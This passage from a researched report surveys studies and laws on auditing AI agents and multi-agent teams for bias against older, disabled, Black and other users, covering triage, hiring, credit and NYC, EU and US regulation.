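Telling the agent more about the user didn't solve the problem. When Li and colleagues showed GPT-6 Astra the user's profile, its answers to older adults became shorter, and the share of their requirements it met on information-finding tasks fell by 7 percentage points. Making it ask a question first didn't help either. Across the main experiment, only 24% of the agents' questions concerned something the user had left out.

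There is less evidence about disability. In *Are We There Yet?*, Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026) had eight blind people use a computer agent for three weeks in their ordinary work. They gave it 1,258 commands in programs such as Word and Excel, and GPT-5 completed 52.5% of them. In one failure, the agent wrongly reported that Word had no option for custom margins. A blind user may have to rely on such a report, which a sighted user could check by looking at the menu.

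The study had no sighted comparison group, so it doesn't show that the agent worked less well for blind people. But after repeated failures, some participants stopped giving the agent similar tasks. A company that looked only at its usage logs could therefore see the agent's success rate for a group rise because the people it served worst had given up.

### Can a model stand in for the user?

Recruiting people is slow and expensive, so developers usually have another language model play the user. This simulated user receives a goal and instructions, writes messages to the agent and answers its questions. It can hold thousands of conversations overnight.

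The choice of simulator affects the result. When Seshadri and colleagues kept the same agent and changed only the model that played the customer, the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. This 8.9-point difference is almost as large as the gap between the two dialects.

They then compared simulated customers with real ones at six levels of difficulty. The average error was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for AAVE speakers. Part of the error comes from how they defined difficulty. They classed a task as hardest if the agent had failed it in all five simulated runs. Some of those failures were presumably bad luck, so even a rerun with the same simulator might go better. But this can't explain why the error was larger for AAVE speakers, because both groups drew from the same tasks.

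The simulated customers were also unusually polite, using words such as "please" or "thank you" in 39% of their messages, compared with 20% for people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found similar faults in a larger study with 451 people and 31 simulators. The simulated users were too cooperative and too much alike. They gave all their information early and rarely pushed back when the agent made a mistake. As a result, the agent was more successful with them than with people. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 for resemblance to human users, while groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. More capable models weren't reliably better at simulating users.

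By contrast, in *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), people with experience in service jobs rated the realism of simulated customers at an average of 4.12 out of 5. Both findings can be true, because each conversation may sound realistic even if a thousand of them vary far less than a thousand real ones.

Variety matters most for a bias audit. A model told to play an elderly woman may produce a caricature, as GPT-4o did with its invented flood victims, and the audit would then measure how the agent treats the caricature. Li and colleagues warn against applying their results to real older people. Simulated users are good for finding faults quickly and for checking whether an update has made things worse. To estimate the size of a gap, an auditor needs at least a small sample of real users from each group to measure how far off the simulation is for that group.

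### When two runs diverge

In a long task, two matched runs are alike only at the start. Suppose the hiring agent searches for "accountant" in one run and "accountant, certified" in the other. It then reads different CVs in each run, so step 12 of the first has no counterpart in the second. The runs might have diverged because of the name or by chance.

Comparing only the later steps that both runs reach can reverse the result. If an agent opens every man's CV but only the most impressive women's, it will invite a larger share of the women whose CVs it opens than of the men. A tester who counts only the opened CVs will find a bias in favour of women.

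One partial remedy is to replay the agent from a fixed point. The tester saves everything the agent has at that point, such as its search results, notes and inbox, then changes the name throughout and runs the next step many times. Researchers already do this for other purposes. Kodandaram and colleagues reran their participants' commands on four more models, each time in a freshly opened program. Li and colleagues reused the same opening requests when they tested the effect of showing the profile. Replay gives a clean comparison of one step and takes a modest amount of computing. But the saved state comes from a single run, and if the agent would rarely have reached that point for a certain group, the result is weak evidence of what happens to that group.

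Component tests go further and examine each part of the agent separately, as Dey and Jensen did with retrieval and screening. *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (Park, Shim and Gong, 2026) divided phone tasks into subgoals and ran the same tasks on phones filled with different users' content. For six agents, the share of subgoals reached was 7 to 15 percentage points lower on screens whose content depended on the user. The users differed in their interests, not in race or age, but the same method would work for either.

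The study also shows why an average can mislead. One agent, MAI-UI, completed 53.4% of tasks overall, but it completed only 25.8% of task types for every user. Subgoal scores can mislead too, because Park and colleagues counted only the screens that an agent reached, so runs that failed earlier drop out of the later scores. Counting only the CVs that an agent opened creates the same problem.

The remaining option is to run the whole task many times for each group and compare the totals, including success rates, prices, requests for documents and hand-overs. The runs need to match only at the start, and the totals capture the combined effect of all the steps. This is also the most expensive method because, as described earlier, noisy results require large samples, and it can reveal a gap without explaining it. An auditor with a limited budget could do a moderate number of full runs first,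 use the logs to find where the groups begin to differ, and spend the rest on replaying that step.

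## Tests of several agents working together

A company might build its hiring agent as a team in which one agent searches for candidates, another screens the CVs, a third argues against each candidate and a fourth draws up the shortlist. Testing each agent separately takes less work than testing every team, since a provider could reuse the result in every team the agent joined, but it is sufficient only if agents that are fair individually are also fair as a team.

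There is no general guarantee that they do. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, proved that parts which are fair in isolation can form an unfair system, and that unfair parts can form a fair one. Their running example is online advertising. Suppose, with invented figures, that an employer bids to show a job advert to half of all qualified people, men and women alike. A grocery service bids for 60% of the women and 20% of the men, because those are the shares who want its product, and it wins whenever both bid. The chances of seeing the job advert are then

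women: (1 − 0.60) × 0.50 = 0.20

men: (1 − 0.20) × 0.50 = 0.40

Each advertiser would pass a test of its own bidding, yet women see the job advert half as often. The proof shows that this can happen, but experiments are needed to measure how often it happens in teams of language models.

### Five agents and one patient

Wang and colleagues ran the most direct experiment in *Disparity Laundering*. They took 120 real emergency cases and wrote five versions of each, one with no race stated and four with the race given as white, Black, Hispanic or Asian. For example, "A 47-year-old male" became "A 47-year-old Black male", and every other character stayed the same.

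Each team had five agents, all running on the same model and playing an emergency doctor. Each agent first rated the patient's urgency from 1 (most urgent) to 5 and made five other decisions, such as whether to admit the patient. The agents then had two rounds of discussion, in which each saw some of the others' answers and could change its own. In a final call, the model played the senior doctor, read the five agents' last answers, and made the team's decision.

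The researchers varied which agents could see each other's answers. In one pattern, every agent saw all the others' answers. In a ring, each saw those of its two neighbours. In a chain, each saw only those of the agent before it. In a hub, one agent saw the other four agents' answers, while those four saw only the answers of that one. The researchers tested each of five models in all four patterns and ran each of the 20 set-ups three times.

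Before the agents conferred, changing the stated race changed the urgency of care in 6.2% to 10.6% of readings. Each reading is the median of the five agents' first answers, so a single agent might vary more. When the urgency differed, the black version received more urgent care about 2.4 to 9 times as often as the white version.

After discussion, the black version still got the more urgent rating on average in all 20 set-ups. The gap was in that direction in 57 of the 60 runs and exactly zero in the other three. Its size ranged from 0.019 to 0.069 of an urgency level.

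These gaps are small. The largest came from the Mistral team in which all the agents could see one another. In 360 pairs of decisions, that team gave the black version of the patient more urgent care 35 times, the white version more urgent care 10 times, and both versions the same urgency 315 times. Ordinary mistakes mattered far more for any one patient, since the teams were off by 0.7 to 1.0 levels on average in the 60 cases with a reference rating. But even a small difference, if it consistently favors one group, affects who waits in a busy emergency department.

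The statistics are descriptive, with no significance tests and no noise floor. Chance is still a poor explanation for the direction, since 438 pairs across all the set-ups favoured the black version and 121 the white one. However, the 60 runs aren't independent, because they all used the same 120 cases, and a few sensitive cases could have favoured the same version each time.

Wang and colleagues also report that every model had at least one communication pattern that amplified its gap, or at least failed to shrink it. This is much weaker evidence, because random variation was about as large as the effects in question. The Mistral agents' first answers had a gap of 0.022 in the ring runs and 0.086 in the chain runs, although no agent had yet seen another's answer, so the communication pattern can't have caused the difference. Averaged over all 20 set-ups, the gap was 0.044 both before and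 after the discussion (calculated from the published figures), so on average the discussion neither reduced the bias nor added to it.

### Why no agent can see the gap

In one case, a 47-year-old man with a history of sudden cardiac arrest has a fever two days after a procedure. When the text called him white, all five agents rated him 3 and kept that rating. When it called him black, three agents rated him 2 and two rated him 3. After one round of discussion, those two switched to 2, so the two teams' unanimous final ratings differed by one level.

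Either rating is defensible, and neither record contains an apparent mistake. The two dissenting agents had given the answer that would have made the decisions equal, but they saw only that they disagreed with the other agents. No agent on the team could know that another version of the patient existed. Wang and colleagues call this "disparity laundering", in which a team turns a biased starting point into what looks like a neutral consensus.

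Written explanations wouldn't have helped auditors detect the bias. The researchers reran part of the experiment with two models and required every agent to give its reasons. The two versions got different ratings in 62 of 720 pairs, and none of the 1,983 rationales behind those decisions mentioned race.

Testing each agent separately can still be useful, though. A matched-pair test of the team members would have found the race bias in all five models, in the same direction as the teams' later bias.

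### Five attempts at a repair

| Change to the team | Effect on the gap between black and white versions |
|---|---|
| Tell the final step to ignore race and other non-clinical traits | Moved by about 0.02 at most, in no consistent direction |
| Remove the race word from the final step's input | Moved by about 0.02 at most, in no consistent direction |
| Warn every agent about stereotypes | Grew in 17 of 20 set-ups |
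| Give each of the five agents a different version of the patient | Internal gap fell by 67% to 94% where every agent saw all the others |
| Remove the race word for every agent | Zero by design |

The changes to the final step came too late, because the agents had already written their numbers for the man with a fever. Those who read the version describing him as Black had all written 2, and those who read the version describing him as white had all written 3. Deleting the word "Black" afterwards does not change those numbers.

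It is less clear why the warning about stereotypes backfired. The original gap already favoured black patients, so the warning may have encouraged more of the same compensation, but the experiment didn't test this.

In the mixed-version team, each of the five agents read about a different patient, who was white, black, Hispanic, Asian or of unstated race. The agents could now compare the versions in their discussion, which had not been possible before. This worked best when all the agents saw one another. In the chain, which never brings the five views together, the gap widened for three of the five models.

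The 67% to 94% figure relies on two different measures of the gap. For an ordinary team, Wang and colleagues measured the gap between two committed decisions. A mixed-version team makes only one decision, so they measured the gap between its black-version and white-version agents in the last round. Measured in the last round for both kinds of team, the gap shrinks by 58% to 100% in the ring and the all-see-all pattern, with two teams overshooting slightly. Even that comparison overstates the repair's effect, because the two agents in a mixed team can read each other's answers and settle on the same number, while their counterparts in ordinary teams are in separate runs and can't.

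The decision is equal across races because the team always reads the same five versions, whatever the real patient's race, so race can't affect the outcome except by chance. Deleting the race word for every patient also makes the decision equal, with about the same accuracy and no need for invented patients. The mixed team might be worth its complexity when other details reveal race and can't all be deleted, but the experiment didn't include such cases.

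### A sex difference that came and went

*Disparity Laundering* also describes a bias that a test of single agents would have missed. In 118 cases that differed only in the patient's sex, agents running on Qwen3 showed no sex gap in their first decisions about imaging, such as X-rays. In the hub pattern, the first round of discussion then moved the gap in ten cases, always towards more imaging for men. The committed decisions showed no sex disparity.

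Ten out of ten is striking, since a fair coin lands the same way ten times in a row about once in 500 attempts. But the researchers describe the finding as exploratory, and with six kinds of decision and several stages, a pattern like this will occasionally appear by chance. The finding also comes from only one model. Because the gap was gone by the end, no patient in the experiment would have received different care. Wang and colleagues call this laundering too, but it could equally be called self-correction.

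### Bias that no member showed

A team whose decisions are more biased than those of any member would be better evidence. Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, looked for this in 20 teams, each with three different models. The teams predicted either whether a person earned more than $50,000 or whether a bank customer was a high credit risk. The models in a team discussed each person until they agreed or had completed five rounds.

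Here bias meant the difference between accuracy for men and accuracy for women. In one team working on an income task, the three models had gaps of 0.109, 0.108 and 0.115 when they worked alone. Together they had a gap of 0.133 or 0.136, depending on how the discussion ran. A second team had a gap as low as 0.077, smaller than the 0.095 of its fairest member.

In the median comparison, the accuracy gap fell by 3% on the income data and 8% on the credit data. But in the worst 5% of comparisons, it grew by at least 38% and 45%, respectively, and on some measures the bias grew up to tenfold. Madigan and colleagues conclude that one can't predict a team's bias from the bias of its members.

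That conclusion is reasonable, but these numbers overstate how erratic the teams were. The income test used 488 people, and about a third of that dataset are women. Correcting the predictions for three women would change the gap by about 0.02, which is roughly the excess in the team that got worse. Percentage changes also become very large when the starting gap is close to zero. For example, going from 0.003 to 0.03 is a tenfold increase. The researchers also didn't rerun any cases with the person's sex changed, so the results don't show that sex affected any particular decision.

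In *Beyond Outcome Gaps*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used matched CVs to test a two-stage hiring committee in which agents played roles such as recruiter and head of engineering. They recorded each agent's private assessment, arguments, votes and requests for further checks. With GPT-5.4-mini, agents privately flagged concerns about career breaks for 94% of candidates who had one and 32% of those who didn't, but the two groups were hired at similar rates.

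Zhao and colleagues also found a racial difference that appeared only in the committee. A single agent asked for further checks on white and black British candidates almost equally often, in more than 87% of cases. The committee did so for 30.5% of white candidates and 35.7% of black ones. Teamwork could have caused this difference, but the single agent's rates were so high that they left little room for a gap, as did the high acceptance rates in Karvonen and Marks's tests. The committee's hiring rates call for the same caution, because it hired 92.5% of candidates in the runs used to test repairs.

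As in AgentFairBench, no checks were carried out, but the requests for them still suggest a way to reduce unequal treatment. Instructions aimed at specific faults, such as using one standard for requesting checks, cut the researchers' overall measure of unequal treatment by 72.3%, while a general reminder to be fair made it slightly worse.

### When discussion adds to bias and when it reduces it

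Majority voting can widen or narrow the gap between demographic versions of a case. Suppose each of five agents independently rates a borderline patient as urgent 60% of the time in one version and 40% in the other. A majority will rate the patient as urgent 68% of the time in the first version and 32% in the second, so the gap grows from 20 points to about 37. In a clearer case, where each agent says "urgent" 90% of the time in one version and 80% in the other, the majority does so 99% and 94% of the time, and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 5. A team test that uses mostly clear cases could therefore make teamwork appear to fix bias, even if it increases bias in borderline cases.

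Discussion can go further than voting because agents copy one another. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, borrowed a model from the physics of magnets to describe this. If *m* is the share of agents choosing option A minus the share choosing B, then in the simplest version the next round gives

*m*(next) = tanh((*J* × *m* + *h*) / *T*)

where *h* is the agents' initial lean towards A, *J* is how strongly they conform and *T* is how random their answers are. (The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1.) Take a slight lean of *h* = 0.05 and set *T* to 1. With weak conformity, *J* = 0.5, the group settles at about 55% for A. With *J* = 1.5, it settles at about 94%. Okawa found this kind of runaway consensus in real model debates, though about investments and the quality of AI-written answers, not about demographic groups.

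In *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, Li, Gao and Wang (2026) adapted DiscrimEval so that agents had to divide 100% of their support among three people who differed in age, gender and race. Support became more concentrated as each agent read the earlier agents' reasoning. A four-stage team's final choices tended to favour younger people, women and black people.

Li and colleagues are only partly right to treat this concentration as bias. A team of agents that strongly favours a white man in one case and a black woman in the next scores as highly biased, even if its preferences balance out across cases. Their prompts also told agents to consider "age, race, gender, and other demographic characteristics", which no sensible employer would do.

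In *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) secretly told some agents to favour female students in borderline predictions of who would pass a course, then measured how far the failure rates moved in their favour. With Gemini 3, biasing each of three agents separately produced shifts of 0.077, 0.103 and 0.008, a total of 0.188. Biasing all three at once produced a shift of 0.366, nearly twice that total.

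In the same test, the joint shift exceeded the sum for GPT-5.4 (0.103 against 0.070) but fell short of it for the models from Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba. This contradicts Wu and colleagues' statement that other models followed similar patterns. Their more useful finding may be a safeguard that adds an ordinary statistical predictor. If the predictor and the language model agree, their answer is used, and if they disagree, a judge agent decides. This cut the average shift by 74% when only the predicting agent was biased, but it worked less well when the judge was biased too.

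The main case for discussion as a remedy for bias comes from *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026). In 600 debates, two agents negotiated how to share intensive-care beds, nursing hours and other scarce resources among eight patients. One agent followed an ethical theory, such as putting the worst-off first. In half the debates, the other had instructions to favour certain demographic groups over medical need. Chaki and colleagues report that the ethical agent moderated the biased one without converting it, and that some joint outcomes were fairer than either agent's opening proposal.

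However, the two agents' final proposals remained very different, so a hospital would still have to choose between them. When the ethical agent prioritized the worst-off patients, its final proposal met 59% of the worst-served patient's needs on average, compared with 6% for the biased agent's proposal.

Mixing different models in a team may reduce bias more. Wang and colleagues built one team from all five of their models, and its racial gap fell from 0.044 to 0.017 during the discussion, lower than in any single-model team. This fits Okawa's finding that varied agents are less prone to runaway consensus. But the result comes from one team and three runs, and in Li and colleagues' experiment a team that mixed two models still became more polarised.

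There is also no safe way to connect the agents. Li and colleagues often saw the most amplification when every agent could read every other agent's answers, and *The Social Cost of Intelligence* (2025) also found that denser communication generally increased stereotyping. Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Corrupting Ties*. When they replaced selected answers with biased ones, the most later decisions changed in teams connected as chains. The results probably differ because the bias starts in different places. In a well-connected team, one planted answer has little influence because the agents also read many ordinary ones, but if all the agents share a bias, more connections expose them to more of it.

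### Running the whole team once per version

Wang and colleagues recommend a "cross-version audit", in which the auditor runs the entire team of agents on one version of a case, resets the team, runs it on another version and compares its final decisions. To test a hiring team, the auditor changes the candidate's name everywhere it appears, including the CV, emails and stored notes, and clears every agent's memory between runs. Otherwise the agents may recognise the candidate from the previous version.

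The auditor should also measure the team's noise floor, and compare requests for further checks as well as final decisions.

Each team in *Disparity Laundering* makes 16 model calls per decision, because five agents answer three times each and the final step adds one. Testing 120 cases in two versions, with three runs of each, therefore takes 11,520 calls, compared with 720 for a single agent. To detect a five-point gap when about 10% of pairs disagree, an auditor needs about 310 pairs, as calculated earlier, or 9,920 calls at one run per version. Repeating one version of each case to measure noise adds another 4,960. This is affordable with short prompts but becomes expensive if each agent spends an hour searching databases, and auditors need to test again after any change of model, prompt or communication pattern.

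Component tests can reduce the cost of an audit. If the team's members show the same bias in matched pairs, as all five models did in the emergency cases, the developer has something to fix before paying for any team runs. She can then spend the larger budget for team runs on borderline cases, where a team is most likely to magnify a difference.

### When the other agents belong to someone else

A cross-version audit requires one organisation to be able to run, reset and rerun every agent. Madigan and colleagues expect different organisations to control the agents in future systems. A hiring agent might ask a job board's agent for candidates and a screening firm's agent for background checks. The employer can't clear those agents' memories or stop their owners from changing the model mid-test. Sending them invented candidates could break a contract or leave false records about people who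 don't exist. Chataigner and colleagues note that restricted access to proprietary models can also prevent auditors from testing each component.

The employer could ask its partners for a test version of their agents that accepts invented people and keeps no record of them afterwards. If it can't get one, it could record the partners' replies and play them back to its own agent with the name changed. This shows how the employer's agent treats Greg and Jamal when their background reports are identical, but not whether the screening firm's agent would have written identical reports.

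The employer could also use Chataigner and colleagues' method to replace a partner's reply with a deliberately biased one, such as a report that raises vague doubts about Jamal. If the hiring agent drops him without asking for evidence, the employer has found a weakness it can fix on its own. It still won't know how often its partners send such reports.

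## Evidence from systems in use, and what the law requires

Every test described so far used cases or conditions that a researcher chose. Once a system is in use, data on real applicants, with their own histories, can reveal unequal results that matched sets miss. Outsiders rarely see such data. The largest exception is data on hiring software that does the same job as a language-model agent but is simpler.

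### Four million job applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,197,168 applications that 3,372,132 people submitted between December 2018 and December 2022. The applications were for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, and all went through software from one vendor, pymetrics. The company supplied the data but could not edit or veto the research.

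Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, trust and planning. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the play of at least 50 current employees from that of random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score from 0 to 1, and anyone above 0.5 was recommended, which was 58.2% of applicants on average. The employer made the final decision, but a typical position drew about 2,400 applications, so a person was unlikely to read an application that wasn't recommended.

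The model received no names from the games, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model it built. Researchers funded by the company had inspected seven of the models and found that the training process constrained them to avoid adverse impact. Readers can therefore compare the vendor's precautions with the study's results for real applicants, which is rarely possible.

Across all positions, the software recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of black applicants. The lowest impact ratio is 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule.

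Bommasani and colleagues then examined each position separately. They counted a position only if its ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after the same correction for multiple tests that AgentFairBench uses. By this standard, 10.6% of the 772 positions with enough data had an adverse impact on black applicants, and these positions received 25.9% of all applications from black people. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% of positions and 14.7% of applications. If black and Asian applicants to those positions had been recommended at the rate of the most successful group, another 11,513 applications from black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have gone forward.

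Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' own summary, says that the system "discriminated" in these positions and that such tools increase racial bias. Their data support a weaker claim. They had no measure of who would have done the job well, so they couldn't tell whether a gap had a good business reason, which matters because adverse impact isn't illegal by itself. They also couldn't show that the tools increased bias, because nobody knows whom these employers would have interviewed without the software.

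### How pooling hides a gap

Stanford HAI's summary illustrates the pooling problem with warehouse and finance jobs. Here is a version with invented numbers.

| Job | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Impact ratio for black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 100 of 200 (50%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 1.00 |
| Finance | 120 of 200 (60%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 0.67 |
| Both together | 220 of 400 (55%) | 200 of 400 (50%) | 0.91 |

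The pooled figure looks fine, but a black applicant for a finance job gains nothing from the tool's generosity in the warehouse.

Pooling can also create a gap that doesn't exist within any job. Suppose the tool recommends 80% of warehouse applicants and 20% of finance applicants, regardless of race. If 300 of 400 white applicants and 100 of 400 black applicants choose the warehouse, and the rest choose finance, the pooled rates are 65% and 35%, for a ratio of 0.54. An auditor who has only the pooled figure can't tell which of these situations produced it.

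Grouping positions into even moderately broad categories hid most of the problem at pymetrics. When the researchers grouped positions by occupation, the only ratios below 0.8 were for black and Asian applicants in architecture and engineering. A provider that reports one bias score for all its customers, or for all the tasks its AI agent performs, can hide bias by pooling results in the same way.

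### Rejected by every employer

The same vendor screened some people repeatedly. Of those who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none, as were 4% of those who applied to ten. As a rough comparison, if rejections were independent and each had the average probability of 41.8%, about 3% of people would be rejected for all four positions and about one in 6,000 for all ten. The researchers' baseline, which uses each position's actual rejection rate, also predicted that fewer people would be rejected for every position they applied to than the researchers observed.

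Part of the reason is that the software stored an applicant's gameplay and reused it for 330 days, so one poor performance could count against them for most of a year. Forty-two of the models also served more than one employer, and an applicant who failed with one employer would automatically fail with the others using the same model.

The study is less convincing on whether sharing a vendor leads to more applicants being rejected by every employer than if employers screened separately. Separate employers would also tend to reject the same weak applicants. Bommasani and colleagues compared their results with an earlier correspondence study that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, whose rejections looked independent of one another. But its researchers wrote the CVs to be about equally appealing, which removed the most obvious reason for employers to reject the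 same people. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that their lack of data on applicants' quality affects this finding.

They also had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models. All 939 applicants with usable results were recommended by at least 52 models. In a more realistic simulation, in which people applied only to positions like those they had already chosen, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

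*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) raises an objection to treating this as a harm in itself. If the number of jobs is fixed and each firm hires the best remaining candidate on a shared list, the number of people without a job needn't rise. A shared algorithm may still change who goes without one, and that would be more troubling if those people came disproportionately from one group.

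Employers whose agents run on the same language model might create a similar pattern, though a weaker one. The pymetrics software always gave the same answer to the same input, while an agent's answers can vary randomly, so a candidate rejected by one employer may be accepted by another. A consistent preference in the model would still affect the candidate at each of these employers.

### New York City's bias audits

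New York City has the best-known law that requires an audit of hiring software. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers tools that produce a score, ranking or recommendation and substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring or promotion. An employer must get an independent audit every year, publish a summary, and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The auditor can't have helped develop, sell or use the tool, and can't have a financial interest in the employer or vendor.

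The auditor computes selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. For a tool that gives scores, she uses the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 100 and 80 of them are men, women get interviews at 0.25 times the rate of men, but the required calculation doesn't include that difference.

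The law sets no pass mark, so an employer may publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool, although anyone who wanted to sue could use that ratio as evidence. The law also requires no figures for age or disability. Bommasani and colleagues add that the city's guidance appears to let a vendor merge data from several employers. In their data, merging would have produced the reassuring ratio of 0.90 for black applicants.

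The hiring agent in this example might fall largely outside the law. The city's guidance excludes software that scans a bank of CVs or invites people to apply, because those people have not yet applied for a specific position. An agent that finds 200 accountants in a database and contacts 40 of them has done most of its selecting before the law applies. The city's rules also cover a score only when the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer can keep its tool outside the law by arguing that the recruiter gives other factors equal weight.

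Many employers seem to have decided that the law didn't cover them. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. This doesn't show that the other employers broke the law, because an outsider can't tell whether an employer uses a tool the law covers. An employer with a bad audit also has a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply, so published audit results may be better than typical ones.

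The New York State Comptroller reviewed enforcement in December 2025 and judged it ineffective. The city agency had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about these tools never reached the right agency. According to *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026), the agency has since begun its own investigations and issued its first real fines, of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

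### What the lawsuits have and haven't established

The most closely watched American case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and was rejected from all of them, often within minutes. A quick rejection suggests that software made the decision, but it isn't evidence of bias.

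Workday doesn't hire people for its customers, and it argued early on that it couldn't be liable as an employer. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent in the legal sense, meaning that it acted on their behalf. She later gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim.

The latest major ruling came on 22 June 2026. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Lin refused to dismiss claims concerning black applicants, women and people over 40. She also allowed a claim that the software uses signs such as gaps in employment to identify disabled applicants, but dismissed a claim about Asian Americans on procedural grounds. Workday had argued that California's law didn't protect out-of-state applicants seeking jobs outside California. Lin held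 that the law could apply if the company directed its conduct from its California headquarters.

A judge who refuses to dismiss a claim decides only that it would be legally valid if the alleged facts were true. No court has found that Workday's tools are biased. The company denies wrongdoing and says its technology considers only job qualifications. That doesn't settle the matter, because a gap in employment may be treated as a job qualification even though it can also be a sign of illness. According to court filings, customers rejected about 1.1 billion applications using Workday's software. This figure indicates how many people the case could affect, but it doesn't measure how many the software treated unfairly.

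In a second California case, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, which began in January 2026, the plaintiffs allege that Eightfold collects outside data, including social media profiles, and scores applicants without telling them. They argue that this makes Eightfold a consumer reporting agency, like a company that compiles credit reports, with a duty to let people see and dispute their files. The plaintiffs don't need to prove discrimination, but if they win, applicants might get the records needed to prove it.

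### The law in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act classifies certain uses as high-risk, including software that targets job adverts, filters applications, evaluates candidates, or decides on promotion and dismissal. Providers will have to manage risks, check their data for bias, keep logs, make human oversight possible, and monitor the system after it goes on sale. Employers and other deployers will also have duties, including monitoring and keeping logs. For hiring systems, the provider generally carries out the required assessment itself, so the Act doesn't guarantee the independent audit that New York City requires. It also sets no impact ratio or other numerical limit.

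These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), now in force, postponed them. The legal guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems is 2 December 2027, because the technical standards and assessment bodies weren't ready. A company that puts a hiring agent into service in Europe today therefore doesn't have to meet these duties yet, though existing discrimination and data protection law still applies.

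Since January 2026, an amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act has barred employers from using AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating, and from using postcodes as a proxy for a protected group. Employers must notify workers that they use AI, but the amendment doesn't require an audit. In California, Civil Rights Council rules that took effect in October 2025 require employers to keep records from automated decision systems for four years. Under these rules, whether an employer tested for bias is relevant evidence in a discrimination case. From January 2027, separate California privacy rules will require many businesses to notify people when software replaces human judgement in major decisions, and in some cases to let them opt out.

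Colorado passed the broadest of these laws in 2024. Its original text required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, healthcare and similar matters. Legislators postponed the law's effective date from February to June 2026 to allow time for further changes, so a deployer there should check the current text before relying on a summary of the 2024 version.

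Employers remain subject to Title VII, but the federal government has largely turned against disparate-impact claims. In the June 2026 opinion described earlier, the Office of Legal Counsel proposed three limits. An employer would need to show only that a practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose. A plaintiff would have to show from the outset that one specific practice caused the gap, and would also have to identify an equally effective alternative with less impact.

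The second limit would be particularly hard to meet with an agent. An applicant might know that a company interviews few women, but could find out only from the company's logs whether the search, the screening or the recruiter was responsible.

The opinion guides federal agencies but doesn't bind courts. It also doesn't end private or state-law claims (National Law Review, *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, 2026). Mills reports that attorneys general from 14 states affirmed in joint guidance in September that they would still enforce disparate-impact law. The EEOC plans to rescind its hiring-test guidelines and has sent the plan to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The planned effective date is January 2027.

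Employers also have to be careful how they respond to an audit. The Office of Legal Counsel relies heavily on *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 case in which the city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better. The Supreme Court ruled against the city because it had no strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case by using the results. An employer that finds a gap and then reorders its shortlist by race could face the same problem. Choosing a different model or prompt before anyone has applied is probably safer, which is another reason to test before release.

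### Which agents the rules cover

These laws apply to certain kinds of decisions, not to agents as such. The table compares the two sets of rules that require a specific assessment.

| Agent | EU high-risk duties from December 2027 | New York City's annual audit |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks people who have applied for a job | Yes | Usually, if its output carries enough weight |
| Searches a database for people to invite to apply | Yes | No |
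| Assesses a consumer's credit | Yes | No |
| Sorts emergency patients by urgency | Yes | No |
| Books travel or compares insurance for its user | Generally no | No |
| Handles returns for an online shop | Generally no | No |

The last two rows include most of the agents that people use every day. A personal assistant could recommend more expensive flights to some users, and a shop's agent could fail more often with speakers of African American Vernacular English, without triggering either requirement. Ordinary discrimination or consumer law might give those users a claim, but it doesn't require anyone to test the agent before release, and users would have to learn of the bias before they could bring a claim.

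A general assistant can also move between rows depending on how it is used. If a recruiter uploads 40 CVs to an ordinary chatbot and asks for the best five, she is using it for a high-risk purpose. Under the EU Act, a company that repurposes a general system in this way can take on the duties of a provider, and a small firm may never realise that it has done so.

### Why a pass may not last

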